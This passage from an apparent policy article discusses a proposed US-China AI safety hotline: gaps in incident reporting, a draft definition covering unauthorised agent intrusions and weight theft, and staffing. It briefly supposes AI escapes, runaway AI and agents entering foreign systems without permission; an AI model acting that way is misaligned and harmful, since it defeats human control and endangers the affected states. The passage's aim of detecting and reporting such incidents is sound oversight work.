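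Even a finished channel between the United States and China may have little information to pass on. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that companies in both countries currently don't give their governments the information it would need. An American official who learned about an escape from a newspaper, for example, would have no useful warning to send to Beijing. Neither US federal law nor the White House accord requires developers to report safety incidents. China's government has broad powers over its technology companies, but it divides AI oversight among several ministries and agencies and has no specialised central body like CAISSI.

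The September announcements also don't define an AI incident, whereas the Chernobyl convention specifies which accidents countries must report and what the notice must contain. A workable first reporting rule could cover any agent from one country that enters a computer system in the other without permission, and any theft of a frontier model's weights. It could require a government to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of an incident, even if the cause is unknown. The requirement to report stolen weights would be harder to accept, because a government may suspect that the other one stole them.

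A channel with these rules would be most valuable if it stopped one country from mistaking a runaway AI for an attack by the other, as the players in RAND's exercises nearly did. For that, it needs regular test messages and round-the-clock staff who have already spoken to each other. The obstacles are mostly political. Trump says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and the two governments are still in dispute over chips. But a warning line limits neither country's research, so it is one of the few measures both could adopt while still competing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could settle the definition and name the people who will staff the line.
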